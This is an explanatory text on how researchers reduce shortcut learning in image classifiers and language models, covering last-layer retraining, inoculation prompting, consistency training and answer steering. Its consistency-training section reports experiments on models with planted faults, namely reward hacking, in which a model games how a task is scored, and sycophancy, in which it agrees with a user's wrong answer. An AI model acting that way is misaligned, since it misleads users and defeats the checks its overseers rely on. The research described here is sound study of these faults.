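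### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies pictures uses many layers to turn each picture into a list of features, and a last layer to weight the features and add them up. The network may rely on a shortcut because the earlier layers never learned the intended feature, or because the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the last layer is usually the cause.

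Researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
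| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of water birds on land, and it did badly on such pictures. When the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. It had learned the intended feature, but the background outweighed that feature when both were present.

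All of these networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every mismatched pair wrong. A new last layer trained on balanced examples could still identify the lower picture well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck, the hardest case. When the digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the new layer could identify even the cars and trucks well. So gradient starvation may hide a feature's influence more often than it stops a network from learning the feature.

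Kirichenko and colleagues keep a trained network's earlier layers and replace the last one with a new layer trained on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. They compared it with other methods on four datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy and shows where the method needs labels for the cue.

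| Method | Cue labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation examples, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Training and validation examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation examples | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
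| New last layer | Validation examples, to train the layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer performs about as well as group DRO and needs far fewer labels, but it lowers average accuracy somewhat, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

Every remedy in the table needs somebody to name the cue first. Just Train Twice comes closest to avoiding this, but its users still choose its settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on examples labelled for the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues say that virtually all methods in the field are tuned this way.

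Retraining one layer also has limits. Image networks tend to classify pictures by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard network went by shape in 21.4% of such pictures. Retraining only its last layer on pictures with their normal texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

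### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Real data often contain several cues that a model can use as shortcuts. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

The ruler calculation can produce a similar effect. Suppose most of the cancer pictures come from one camera, so that the camera agrees with the diagnosis 93% of the time, independently of the other two cues. The model now adds up three cues, with weights of 2.94 for the ruler, ln(93/7) = 2.59 for the camera and 2.20 for the look. Any two outweigh the third, so the model follows the majority.

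Reweighting by ruler removes the first cue and leaves the camera's weight unchanged. Only the camera and the look remain, and the camera always outweighs the look because its weight is 2.59 and the look's is 2.20. In a clinic where neither rulers nor cameras are related to the diagnosis, the original model is right 70% of the time, because the look often determines the answer. The reweighted model is right only 50% of the time there, which makes it useless in that clinic.

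In a trained network, removing the ruler could also increase the weight on the camera, if the ruler had limited how much the network learned from the camera during training.

A team could avoid this by balancing the rulers and cameras together, but the number of groups doubles with every yes-or-no cue. Two labels and ten such cues make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, more than twice the number of pictures in the example. The survey adds that the problem is even harder when nobody knows what the other shortcuts are.

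### Corrected models at new hospitals

A remedy can also fail when a model is used on data from a new source. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examined medical imaging models, in radiology and other fields, that used demographic attributes as shortcuts. Removing these shortcuts narrowed the performance gaps between patient groups, and the models stayed accurate on data like their training data. But the smaller gaps did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

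The repaired ruler model carries over to a new clinic only because the example assumes that the look of a lesion is equally reliable everywhere. If it were less reliable for one group of patients there, a gap between groups would appear even without a shortcut.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* warns against removing every trace of a demographic attribute, because some attributes affect disease risk, as sex does for breast cancer. The paper suggests matching a model's reliance on such an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect, which requires knowing that effect. It also suggests that monitoring a deployed model may be more useful than a guarantee made before deployment.

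### Instructions to misbehave

Recent trials have moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. With restaurant reviews, for example, the training prompt could tell the model to give a high score to any review that mentions the ambiance. Because the instruction accounts for the pattern in the answers, training is less likely to make the pattern a general habit. The instruction is left out of the prompt when the model is in use.

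This resembles the finding that training on insecure code did little harm when researchers presented the code as material for a security course. The correlation stays in the data, and only the apparent reason for it changes. Whoever writes the instruction must know which habit to describe, so the method seems better suited to known cues than unknown ones.

### Training a model to agree with itself

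Consistency training needs no human-written answers. It trains a model to give similar answers to related versions of a prompt, or to repeat the answers it already gives most confidently. This might weaken shortcuts, since a model that relies on a cue should change its answer when the cue changes.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on models with planted faults. To plant a spurious correlation, they took real restaurant reviews and kept only the positive ones that mentioned "ambiance" and the negative ones that did not. They fine-tuned models on 2,019 of these reviews, applied consistency training, and tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Before consistency training, the models' answers followed the planted pattern on an average of 40.3% of the test reviews.

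Reliance on the cue fell in 86 of 173 runs, about what chance would produce. For the five methods that train a model on its own answers, the average change ranged from a fall of 3.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. This may be because the model already relied on the cue when it generated those answers, so training on them did not break the link.

These methods had no systematic effect, but with most of them, individual runs commonly differed from the average by around 10 points. The two remaining methods pair a clean prompt with one that contains a misleading cue. One trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity on both. Training for the same answer lowered reliance by an average of 13.2 points, and training for the same internal activity raised it by an average of 9.5, but with 20 runs each, neither result was statistically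 significant.

The largest models did better. Reliance fell in 9 of 10 runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 25.5 points. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory because they could run only one random seed per setting.

Consistency training affected other planted faults differently. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the way a task is scored, in 111 of 175 runs. It reduced sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer, in only 43 of 174 runs, and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani think the training strengthens habits that stay stable across versions of a prompt and weakens fragile ones. A shortcut that works on nearly every prompt could be stable, so agreement between a model's answers is poor evidence that the shortcut has gone.

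### Correcting answers one at a time

The most recent trial changes neither the data nor the model's parameters. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a given disease. They asked each question twice with the same summary, once for a male patient and once for a female patient. Across 16 diseases, the answer changed in 25.1% of cases, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for high blood pressure. When the answers differed, at least one must have been wrong, because the medical evidence was identical. But the unchanged summary may sometimes have contradicted the gender in the question, which could have affected the model's answers.

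Their method needs neither a named cue nor retraining. A language model processes a prompt layer by layer, and at each layer one can estimate how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". Call this margin *m*, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The method compares the margin at an early layer, *m*ₑ, with the margin at the last layer:

- If the two have opposite signs, the method changes nothing.
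- If they have the same sign and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, the method adds *m*ₑ to the final margin.
- If they have the same sign, the margin has not grown enough and the early preference was "yes", the method subtracts *m*ₑ.

For example, if the early margin is 2 and the final one is 1.5, the method subtracts 2 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". A weak "no" stays as it is.

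The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and spoiled 1.3% of its correct answers. The gain is smaller than those percentages suggest because the model gave far more correct answers than wrong ones. At the published rates, the method would make roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors in about 17,000 answers, raising accuracy from about 87% to 88%. The alternatives did worse. Asking the model to reason step by step, for example, corrected 35.7% of errors but spoiled 47.5% of correct answers.

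After the correction, changing the gender altered the answer in 21.5% of cases, down from 25.1%. The rate fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure, but rose by more than 3 percentage points for two of the 16 diseases.

Sakib and colleagues also checked whether the method acts on errors that involve gender. It corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed and 4.9% of those that remained. The first kind might be easier to reverse, so the researchers also pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by a fixed amount. That corrected the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 13.7% and 14.8%. The method therefore seems to act more on errors that depend on gender, although nothing in it refers to gender.

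The correction leaves the training data untouched, so it does not show where the reliance on gender came from. In a second test, the models judged whether a patient used drugs, with mentions of alcohol and smoking as the misleading cues. Removing those mentions changed 31.7% of the answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. The method works only when the possible answers form a fixed list, and Sakib and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.
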